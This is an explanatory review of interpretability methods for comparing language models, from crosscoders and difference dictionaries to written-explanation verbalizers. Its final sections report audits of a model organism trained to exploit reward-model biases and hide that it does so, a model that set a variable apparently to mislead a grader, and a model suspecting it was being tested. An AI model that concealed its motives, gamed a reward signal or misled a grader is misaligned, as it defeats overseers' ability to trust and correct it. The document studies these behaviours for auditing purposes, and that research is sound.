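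After decoupling, another latent already adds the concept to the base model's reconstruction, so the second ratio fits the latent to the two reconstructions. In the decoupling example, the chat-only latent is active on 90 tokens and the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of them, so the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67.

Minder and colleagues treat a latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both invented latents fail. The limit on the reconstruction ratio is looser because decoder vectors overlap, so even a genuinely chat-specific latent will match some of the base model's reconstruction by accident.

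Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as ordinary shared latents. The latents most affected by the two errors were also the hardest to interpret. Minder's team found the same problems in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, so the errors weren't limited to one training run.

### Counting latents instead of charging for them

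The remedy was to replace the penalty with a fixed budget, using a method called BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder computes

fⱼ(xᵢ) × (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

for every token and latent, keeps the n × k largest values, and sets all other strengths to zero. With k = 100, each token uses 100 latents on average. The loss no longer includes a charge for long decoder vectors.

In the shrinkage example, a base vector of length 0.3 now adds no penalty and removes an error of 0.09, so training keeps it. In the decoupling example, the budget now limits the total number of latent activations. The informative dictionary uses 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 activations, while the dictionary that splits the concept wastes part of the budget by using 90 + 70 = 160.

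For Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of crosscoder gave very different counts by relative norm:

| Latents | With the penalty | With BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed Latent Scaling, while most of the original 3,176 failed. Many genuine latents have a relative norm just below 0.9, so we can't conclude from the smaller count that the new crosscoder found fewer real differences. When Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, more of them passed than in the original set, whatever cut-offs they used.

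With BatchTopK, the relative norm also agreed well with Latent Scaling, with a correlation of 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues found the same contrast between the two methods in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents restore

A latent could be exclusive to the chat model and still have no effect on what the model writes. To check this, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the two models. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected chat latents, and had the chat model's remaining layers process the result:

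h_hybrid = h_base + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat, summed over the selected latents j

They then compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. They measured how much adding the latents reduced this divergence, compared with a hybrid that had no latents added.

They tested this on 512 chats. With the whole dictionary, replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. The penalised crosscoder did equally well, so both kinds of crosscoder capture about the same amount of the difference between the models but divide it up differently.

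For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the researchers also split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms into two halves. Over the same nine tokens, the half with the higher norms reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by only 6%. That first half is about 2% of the dictionary, yet it restored almost two thirds as much of the chat model's behaviour as all the latents together. With the penalised crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half. When the researchers ranked those latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents. The penalised dictionary therefore contained the important latents, even though ranking by relative norm did not identify them.

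The researchers also tried the opposite swap, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this hybrid did slightly better than the one based on the dictionary, so the error contains at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the latents do. The 59% therefore doesn't mean that only 41% is missing from the dictionary. At the start of a response, which often determines whether the model helps or refuses, the dictionary hybrid did much better than the error hybrid.

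### What chat training added to Gemma

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret, and some draw surprisingly fine distinctions. Minder and colleagues tested their interpretations with pairs of similar messages:

| Apparent concept | Message | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 |
| | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |
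| Information that the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" | 52.4 |
| | "What determines the current Gold price?" | 0 |
| Request for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe | 82.2 |
| | A one-sentence apple cake recipe | 0 |

Another latent had a strength of about 48 when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas and zero when the user said it was in Paris. Several others concern refusals. One responded to a question about building a bomb but not to hostile remarks about men or French people, while another did the reverse.

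The researchers confirmed that these two latents affect behaviour by adding their decoder vectors to the chat model's activations while it read a harmless question about making cheese. With the bomb-related latent, the model at first declined to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the other, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, it eventually talked about cheese.

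About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mostly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. Giving the hybrid the chat model's activations at only those tokens restored as much behaviour as the more specific half of the latents did, or slightly more. The same kind of token was often the best place to read a Taboo organism's secret.

### Changes that a crosscoder can miss

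A budget removes most of the false differences, but a crosscoder still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, and so takes precedence over a chat-specific latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they gave each model its own budget, the crosscoder learned more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling and the number of genuine ones didn't rise. Dumas and colleagues therefore recommend also considering difference dictionaries, which are trained directly on activation differences and removed 88% of the divergence in their version of the hybrid test.

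If fine-tuning makes a concept active on every token, the crosscoder can store that change in the constant b_ft, which carries no penalty, as a commenter on the replication noted. The offset studied with the Activation Difference Lens is a change of this kind, so an auditor who looked only at the crosscoder's latents might miss the easiest trace of fine-tuning to find. She should at least examine the difference between b_ft and b_orig, although it will also contain any other average difference between the models.

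A crosscoder also cannot show whether a chat-specific latent is a new concept or an old one that the model now uses on different texts. For example, the latent for false statements is chat-specific, but the base model may well represent falsehood in other texts, perhaps stories about liars, without doing so when a user gets a fact wrong.

### Checking that a concept is missing from the other model

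Written explanations of two models can mislead in similar ways. An explanation has room for only a few concepts, so the original model's explanations might never mention a concept that it represents at 30% of the fine-tuned model's strength. It would then look as if fine-tuning had created the concept, when it had only strengthened it. The verbalizer might also describe one concept in different words for the two models, such as "a green ship" and "a vessel the colour of grass". A simple word count would then treat the shared concept as two concepts, each exclusive to one model.

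The original model may therefore represent "green" even if the concept appears only in the fine-tuned model's explanations. An approach like Latent Scaling could check this by looking for the concept in the original model's activations without relying on the tool that found the difference.

For the ferry, an auditor could run both models on pairs of sentences, one mentioning a green hull and the other a white hull. For each model, she would average the differences between the paired activations to get a direction for "green". She would need to do this separately because fine-tuning can rotate a concept's direction. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, only 61% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between the two models' decoder vectors.

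She could then score each model's activations on "The ferry to Gotland leaves at nine" along that model's own direction, with the white-hull sentences at 0 and the green-hull sentences at 1. If the fine-tuned model scored 0.4 and the original 0.02, the explanations would be right that fine-tuning added the colour. If the original scored 0.3 instead, the explanations would have made a small change look much larger. Sentences about other Swedish ferries would show how much the scores vary when we would expect neither model to represent green.

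The check requires texts that clearly contain the concept and matching texts that don't. These are easy to write for a colour or a secret word, but much harder for a claim that the model is concealing something.

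## Comparing unrelated models and checking written explanations against features

Auditors may want to compare models from different companies, or an old model with a replacement trained from scratch. Crosscoders can do this, but identifying which concepts the models share is much harder when they have no common ancestor.

### Matching tokens and directions

A fine-tuned model has the same tokenizer as the original model and most of the same directions that represent concepts, whereas unrelated models share neither.

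*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) handles models that split text into different tokens by matching stretches of text. For example, one model may read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". The program extends the shorter stretch until the two texts match, then keeps only the activation at the last token of each. Attention is causal, so both activations are computed from the same characters. This method aligned over 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models in the study. Most failures involved unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

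However, the program skips special tokens, such as those that separate the turns of a chat. The Taboo organisms' secrets and many of Gemma's chat-only latents showed up best at these tokens, so a comparison of unrelated models may miss some of the most informative positions.

A more serious problem is that two models can represent "green" equally well along entirely different directions. Their activations may also have different numbers of entries (4,096 for one model in the study and 2,880 for another), which makes it impossible to subtract one from the other. Even when the numbers match, the difference has no clear meaning. A crosscoder avoids this problem because each model has its own decoder vectors.

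### Reserving latents for each model

Crosscoders favour shared latents. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares them to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate everything. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for new ideas would miss it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's remedy is the dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC), where "feature" is another word for latent. Before training, they reserve some latents for model A and some for model B, and leave the rest shared. They fix model B's decoder vectors at zero for all of A's latents, and the reverse. The reconstructions are

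h̃_A = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,A, summed over A's latents and the shared ones

h̃_B = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,B, summed over B's latents and the shared ones

The strength of a latent reserved for A also depends only on A's activation. Model B's reconstruction error therefore doesn't affect the latent, and training doesn't push it to become shared.

The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. They applied a random transformation to model B's concept vectors to imitate a model with different directions. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually had a higher false positive rate. Some false positives were shared concepts wrongly classified as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

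Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm. But false alarms may be very common, because the reserved latents fill up whether or not there are enough real differences. If a model has 6,500 reserved latents and only 1,000 concepts of its own, most of them will represent something else or nothing. The relative decoder norm can't identify these latents, because it is exactly 0 or 1 for every reserved latent by design.

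*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tries one possible remedy, applying an extra penalty to the reserved latents in some of its 36 DFCs. The penalty favors using a shared latent unless the concept needs an exclusive one.

### Differences between four open models

The DFC study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each DFC had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model, and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats.

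To check that the shared latents connected the models, the researchers translated a direction that makes Llama sycophantic into one for Qwen. They found the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to that direction and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, weighting them by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic too.

The most striking exclusive latent was Qwen's latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the latent, Qwen answered with propaganda, and when they suppressed it, Qwen answered more truthfully. DeepSeek's model had a similar latent. In Llama, strengthening a latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, though suppressing it had no clear effect.

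Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political differences because of earlier work on censorship, but they also found an unexpected latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing the latent led the model to try to write out song lyrics and passages from novels, though it mostly made them up. Strengthening it caused the model to refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

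These successes came from a very large pool of candidates. For the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the numbers were:

| Reserved latents | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as worth checking | 251 | 351 |

Most of the flagged latents concerned general safety topics, such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many had a close counterpart among the other model's reserved latents. Both models refuse requests on these topics similarly. The study suggests that the models may implement the same behaviour differently, but these latents could also be false positives.

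The DFC found the Communist Party latent in all five training runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Three of the runs differed only in their random starting point, while the other two reserved fewer latents. More specific latents appeared less consistently. For example, a latent about the persecution of Falun Gong appeared in only one run.

### What the exclusivity score measures

The true differences between real models are unknown, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity using an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from one model's activations to the other's, trained without the crosscoder. They translated a latent's decoder vector with this map, added the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated vector to the second's, and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The DFC's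 reserved latents received the top score of 5 more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder did.

However, a latent can also score 5 because the map translated it badly. For example, a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, but the translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen probably does have some representation of islands. Other latents that scored 5 concerned hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen.

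The score therefore works better for comparing two kinds of crosscoder than for proving that a particular concept is missing from a model. The same caution applies to the finding that the two main political latents had almost no effect in the other model, because that model has no decoder vector for them and the researchers presumably had to translate the latents' vectors too.

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive latent has no direct linear counterpart in the other model. Llama may still be able to explain what alignment with the Communist Party is. Anthropic's announcement describes the latent less precisely, as absent from the American models. Neither account establishes whether the developers trained these behaviours deliberately.

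### When "shared" latents point in unrelated directions

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) found in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* that the shared latents can be just as hard to interpret. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, while a dense model uses all its weights for every token. The researchers trained a five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and simple stories. Both models used the same number of weights per token. The researchers then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer.

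A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared because their two decoder vectors had similar lengths, but the cosine between the two vectors was often close to zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

The cosines alone don't support that conclusion. If we rotated all of one model's activations and adjusted its weights to compensate, the model would write the same text, but its decoder vectors would have different cosines with the other model's. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so we would expect cosines near zero even if two independently trained models had identical concepts.

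The researchers also tried designating some latents as shared and forcing each to have the same decoder vector in both models. By relative norm, this crosscoder had 910 latents specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The designated latents had cosines of about 1, as the constraint requires. Other latents in the shared range had low cosines, and a few were close to −1.

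Cosines of −1 are odd, since unrelated directions would almost never be exactly opposite. One possible explanation is that these latents correct the designated ones. If a concept has the vector a in one model and b in the other, a crosscoder can represent it with two latents:

v = (a + b)/2 and w = (a − b)/2, so that a = v + w and b = v − w

The designated latent adds v to both reconstructions, while the correcting latent adds w to one and subtracts it from the other. Both latents count as shared, with cosines of 1 and −1, although neither represents the concept alone. Chaudhari and colleagues haven't yet examined what their latents represent, so this is still a guess.

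A shared latent usually means that a fine-tuned model and its original represent the same concept in about the same direction. When the models are unrelated, it means only that the latent's strength on each token helps to reconstruct both models' activations. Two different concepts could share a latent in this way if they tend to occur together. If one model represents legal contracts and the other formal language, a crosscoder trained mostly on contracts might merge the two. A researcher could tell them apart by testing both models on formal letters that aren't contracts, or by checking whether the latent's two decoder vectors affect the models' behaviour in the same way.

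### Finding changes in how a model uses old concepts

DFCs seem less suited to comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests of such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that latents reserved for one model resembled latents reserved for the other. Fine-tuning often changes when or how strongly a model uses a concept it already had, which is hard to describe when each latent is either shared or exclusive to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, and two other designs approach the problem differently.

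The simplest design is a difference dictionary, a sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences, which uses no latents for what the models represent equally strongly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares it with a crosscoder for a small model. The crosscoder has to reconstruct 1,920 numbers per token, while the difference dictionary has to reconstruct only 960.

A difference dictionary can also capture a change that occurs only on some texts. In a standard crosscoder, each latent has one strength for both models, so the ratio between its two contributions is the same on every text. If fine-tuning doubled a concept's strength in medical questions but left it unchanged in stories, one latent could not represent both cases. A difference dictionary could, because the difference between the models would be zero in stories and clearly visible in medical questions.

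*SAE on activation differences* describes a two-week project in which researchers trained such a dictionary on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To find important latents, they picked tokens where the two models made very different predictions, then estimated which latent would most shift the base model's prediction toward the chat model's.

One latent appears to suppress a phrase. After "I'm here to help with any questions", a hybrid that switched from the base model to the chat model after layer 13 continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding the latent's decoder vector reduced this to 2%. An explanation of a difference might easily miss such a change, because verbalizers tend to describe what fine-tuning added. The researchers noticed the suppression only by looking through the latent's effects on predictions, and they call their findings preliminary.

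A difference dictionary doesn't show whether a concept is new or merely stronger, because it never receives the original activations. A tied crosscoder is meant to show this. It gives each concept three strengths: s for when both models use it, o for when only the original does, and t for when only the fine-tuned model does. The reconstructions are

h̃_orig = Σ (sⱼ + oⱼ) dⱼ,orig and h̃_ft = Σ (sⱼ + tⱼ) dⱼ,ft

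All three strengths use the same pair of decoder vectors, so they apply to the same concept even when the models use it on different texts. This should prevent the latent decoupling seen in standard crosscoders.

In an exploratory test on the same two Gemma models, one concept was active in the chat model when the assistant refused a request and in the base model on refusals in ordinary text. Chat training had apparently given an existing concept a new use. A tied crosscoder can therefore distinguish a new concept from an existing one used in a new context, but only if its three strengths represent the same concept.

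### A feature check for written explanations

If a latent is specific to one model, that model's written explanations should mention the latent's concept more often than the other model's do on text where the latent is active. Researchers can use this prediction to test explanations of differences that nobody planted, unlike the secrets in model organisms.

The check needs a latent that has passed an independent test, such as Latent Scaling for related models. The dictionary and the verbalizer should also use activations from the same layer.

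One candidate is the chat-specific latent in Gemma that was active when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas and inactive when the user said Paris. A researcher could write 100 messages with a false claim and 100 matching messages with a true one, and keep the pairs where the latent is active only on the false claim. She would then run both models on every message in those pairs and have the same verbalizer explain both models' activations where the latent is most active. A judge who doesn't know which model each explanation came from would count how many explanations say the user is mistaken.

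The judge should not count an explanation that gives only the general topic, such as "a message about the Eiffel Tower". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates descriptions of latents, similarly instructs its judge not to reward a description that gives only the topic of the whole sentence.

These invented counts show how two verbalizers might do, with 100 explanations for each combination:

| Explanations that mention a mistake | Chat model, false claims | Base model, false claims | Chat model, true claims | Base model, true claims |
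| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbalizer 1 | 62 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| Verbalizer 2 | 62 | 60 | 5 | 4 |

On the chat model alone, the verbalizers look equally good. Both mention a mistake 62% of the time when the latent is active and 5% of the time when it is inactive. But verbalizer 2 mentions the mistake almost as often for the base model. Verbalizer 2 may be recovering the sentence about Texas and identifying the error from information in its own weights.

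To measure the effect of the model, the researcher subtracts the base model's rate from the chat model's for each kind of claim, then compares the results:

effect = (chat − base, false claims) − (chat − base, true claims)

This is (62 − 18) − (5 − 4) = 43 percentage points for verbalizer 1 and (62 − 60) − (5 − 4) = 1 point for verbalizer 2. If the messages are independent, the standard errors are about 7 points, so only verbalizer 1 shows evidence of reading something specific to the chat model.

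This result could also occur if Verbalizer 1 explains the base model's activations poorly in general. To check this, the researcher should repeat the test with a latent that both models share, perhaps one for famous buildings. If the explanations mention buildings equally often for both models, this problem is much less likely to be the reason for the 43 points.

An effect could be small because the concept was too weak to appear in a short explanation, or because the latent's description is inaccurate. It would help to test many latents, including some specific to the base model, and to try each latent's concept on texts chosen for the others.

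The check is harder to apply to unrelated models, because verbalizers are less reliable at reading other model families and each model may need its own verbalizer. A verbalizer for Qwen, for example, would normally start as a copy of Qwen and might avoid the same political topics. If it didn't mention Tiananmen Square, the omission could come from the verbalizer's training rather than from the activation.

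### Agreement between explanations and features

A limited search found no experiment that tests written explanations against latents specific to one model. The closest evidence is from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who checked whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder supported the claims in natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations. They generally found strong agreement, but say it is hard to measure precisely because the claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that latents represent.

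This agreement is weak evidence that explanations describe the model's state, since both methods may reflect only the text. On a passage about Korean history, many active latents will concern Korea or history, and a verbalizer that only recovers the passage will mention those topics too.

A text-only baseline would show how much of the agreement arises this way. Another model could write descriptions from the passage alone, in the same style and at the same length, and the same judge could compare them with the latents. If those descriptions agreed with the latents as often as the NLA's did, the agreement would not be evidence that the NLA uses anything beyond the text.

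Disagreement is also ambiguous. False details in an explanation will often have no matching latent, but a true claim will also lack one if the dictionary never learned the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such dictionaries have unpredictable gaps.

Agreement between written explanations and features means more when it concerns something the text doesn't contain. In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 anyway. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An analysis based on sparse latents supported this, because latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude was reading the problem.

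Even this case doesn't fully rule out text inversion, because the verbalizer could in principle have recovered the problem and solved it. A better test would be to run the same problem through a related model that reliably gets it wrong. If the explanations and the latents both changed to that model's wrong answer, neither the text nor a verbalizer that solved the problem correctly could account for the change.

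## Audits of models with a known hidden behaviour

The hidden aims that worry auditors are harder to check than a secret word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose dozens of odd habits came from one hidden motive. Agents that could read NLA explanations found the motive more often than agents that couldn't. But the agents examined only one model, and the verbalizer had started as a copy of it, so the information that revealed the motive may not have come from the activations.

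### The reward-model audit

Companies often train chat assistants with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The assistant learns to write answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so an assistant could learn to exploit those mistakes even if it could identify the resulting answers as worse.

Researchers had trained the Haiku variant to do this in two stages. They first trained it on a corpus that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. The researchers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

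The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked information about the earlier work on the audited model. Depending on the run, it could talk to the audited model, read NLA explanations, look at latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or search the training data. It then wrote a report on the model's odd behaviours and their common cause.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To count as a success, a report had to establish that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading instructions until Claude's grades matched theirs, and then used those instructions for every run.

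Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents with NLAs but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models.

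NLAs also raised the win rate when the agent could search all the training data. They didn't help when it could search only the first-stage corpus, because a query such as "reward model" turned up the invented documents almost immediately. Agents did better with that corpus alone than with all the data, because when they had all of it they mostly searched the data from later training, where they expected to find the cause. NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to the motive behind it, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

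The SAE didn't reliably help in any combination of tools. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own training data, including the invented documents. Here, the researchers trained the SAE and the NLA only on generic data, which probably contained too little about reward-model bias for the SAE to learn a latent for it.

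### What the verbalizer already knew

The NLA's training data didn't mention the fictional paper, but its verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of the altered model, which had already learned about it. The researchers chose this starting point because they would do the same when auditing a real product. They acknowledge that the NLA's initial weights contained this knowledge and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the altered model had learned.

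This leaves two explanations for why the verbalizer mentioned reward models. The activation may have represented the chocolate as a way to exploit a known bias. Or it may have represented only a recipe with chocolate, and the verbalizer added the mention of the bias from facts it had learned. Training wouldn't necessarily discourage this, because the reconstructor had learned the same facts, so "a known reward-model bias" might help it infer that the recipe contains chocolate.

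Some evidence suggests that the NLA's mentions of reward models came from the activations rather than from knowledge in its own weights. Earlier interpretability work had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer the NLA read, and often found such features at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA mentioned reward models most often at the same token. NLAs that read a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. These NLAs probably also started as copies of the altered model. If so, their weights held the same knowledge, and the biases they mentioned should have been enough to trigger it. The earlier work likewise found no reward-model-bias features at later layers.

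This is suggestive, but NLAs from different training runs may differ for other reasons. In a test on nine prompts, mentions of reward models generally increased over training, with a spike halfway through that the researchers can't explain. A more direct test would compare the altered model with the ordinary Haiku 3.5, train an NLA from each, and apply both NLAs to both models:

| Verbalizer started as a copy of | Activations from the altered model | Activations from the ordinary model |
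| --- | --- | --- |
| The altered model | The audit as reported | Mentions of reward models would come from the verbalizer's knowledge or the text |
| The ordinary model | Mentions above the rate on the right would come from the activations | Rate of mentions by chance or from the text |

In describing the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report any run on the ordinary Haiku 3.5, any NLA trained from it or any exchange of verbalizers. The crossed runs should be feasible, because NLAs often transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model. The crossed run in the top right would be an easy place to start because it needs no new training.

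Since the ordinary model might leave out the chocolate, both models should process the altered model's recipe, as well as prompts that stop before the reply. Counting mentions of "reward model" and "Oxford" separately would also help, because a verbalizer from the ordinary model was never trained on the fictional paper, but its training may well have covered reward models. If reward models came up only in the top left, naming the motive would seem to require both a trace in the activations and a verbalizer that had learned to interpret it.

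How much the confound matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. The verbalizer got its knowledge from the altered model's weights, so an explanation that names the fictional paper reveals something true about what the model learned, even if the activation represented only chocolate. That is enough to win this game, but it doesn't show that the model was using this knowledge when it added the chocolate. An auditor would need to know that to determine whether the knowledge motivated the model or it added chocolate out of habit.

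*Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* compares SAE latents in the original Llama 3.3 70B with those at three stages in the training of a replica of this organism. Anthropic trained the replica to prefer responses that applied more of the invented biases. The paper selects four latents linked to concealment, one of which was absent from the original model. Repeating the comparison with written explanations would come close to the missing experiment.

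### Reading Claude before release

Anthropic has also used verbalizers to investigate Claude models before release, when nobody knew the right answer in advance. In the best-documented case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an example in which a user who can't sleep is drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and the model replies in Russian.

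The model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian at the word "next", before vodka came up, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They examined five transcripts in which the model switched to five different languages. In each, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the reply switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected from this that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They later found such examples.

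Finding the faulty examples supports the researchers' theory, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer was reading the model's state. The verbalizer started from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which may have learned the same habit from those examples. It could then have recovered "Mom is sleeping in the next" from the activation and inferred Russian itself. An SAE latent for Russia also became active at "next". This is stronger evidence because an SAE is far less capable of making such an inference. A further test would be to run the prompt through a later version that no longer switches languages and check whether the same verbalizer stops mentioning Russian.

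Anthropic was in a good position to make such comparisons, because it kept applying the verbalizer from the early snapshot to later ones. It reports that the explanations remained relevant and useful, but not how the explanations of two snapshots differed on the same prompt. Most of its published uses involve one version of a model:

| Investigation | Versions examined | What the researchers varied |
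| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected language switching | Early Opus 4.6 | The prompt |
| Unspoken suspicion of being in a test | Opus 4.6 | The text, and a vector added to the activations |
| A false statement apparently meant to fool a grader | Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing |
| Changes in SAE latents during training | Several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 | The checkpoint |

In the Mythos Preview case, the model had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. A reader of the transcript might well suspect the same, so it is unclear how much the explanations added.

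On 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They did so in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Since the texts differ, the verbalizer may just be recognising the benchmark. The researchers also added a vector for "undergoing testing" at every layer of the model. On all six evaluations, adding the vector increased mentions of testing and subtracting it reduced them. But the model could also write different responses, and the vector was added directly to the layer that the verbalizer reads. The experiment therefore shows that the verbalizer responds to this vector, but not that it detects a suspicion the model formed itself.

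Only the last investigation in the table compares versions of a model, and it uses SAE latents instead of written explanations. During training, latents for AI in science fiction became less active on prompts from misalignment tests, and latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. The misalignment prompts were presumably the same for every checkpoint, but the inputs for the other tests may not have been, since some of those tests used whole transcripts. If each checkpoint processed its own responses, more careful responses alone could have made the accuracy latents more active.

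### Predicting behaviour with and without explanations

An auditor normally has the transcript as well as the activations, so an explanation needs to add information that the transcript lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether explanations add such information, using a procedure called CHIVE. CHIVE samples a model's responses to real user prompts and finds unexpected behaviours. An agent then edits each prompt in several ways to find out what causes the behaviour.

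In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims came from edits that had changed it by at most 15. A predictor agent received the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times, but none could run the edit.

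These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma (0.5 is chance):

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when the target model was Qwen3-8B. Using more queries or more token positions made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions.

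The predictors did use the tools' output. Access to the NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA explanations described famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the choice to the streamer's fame and wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. In another case, the explanations helped by showing that Gemma was repeating a memorised claim about a piece of code, regardless of the surrounding context.

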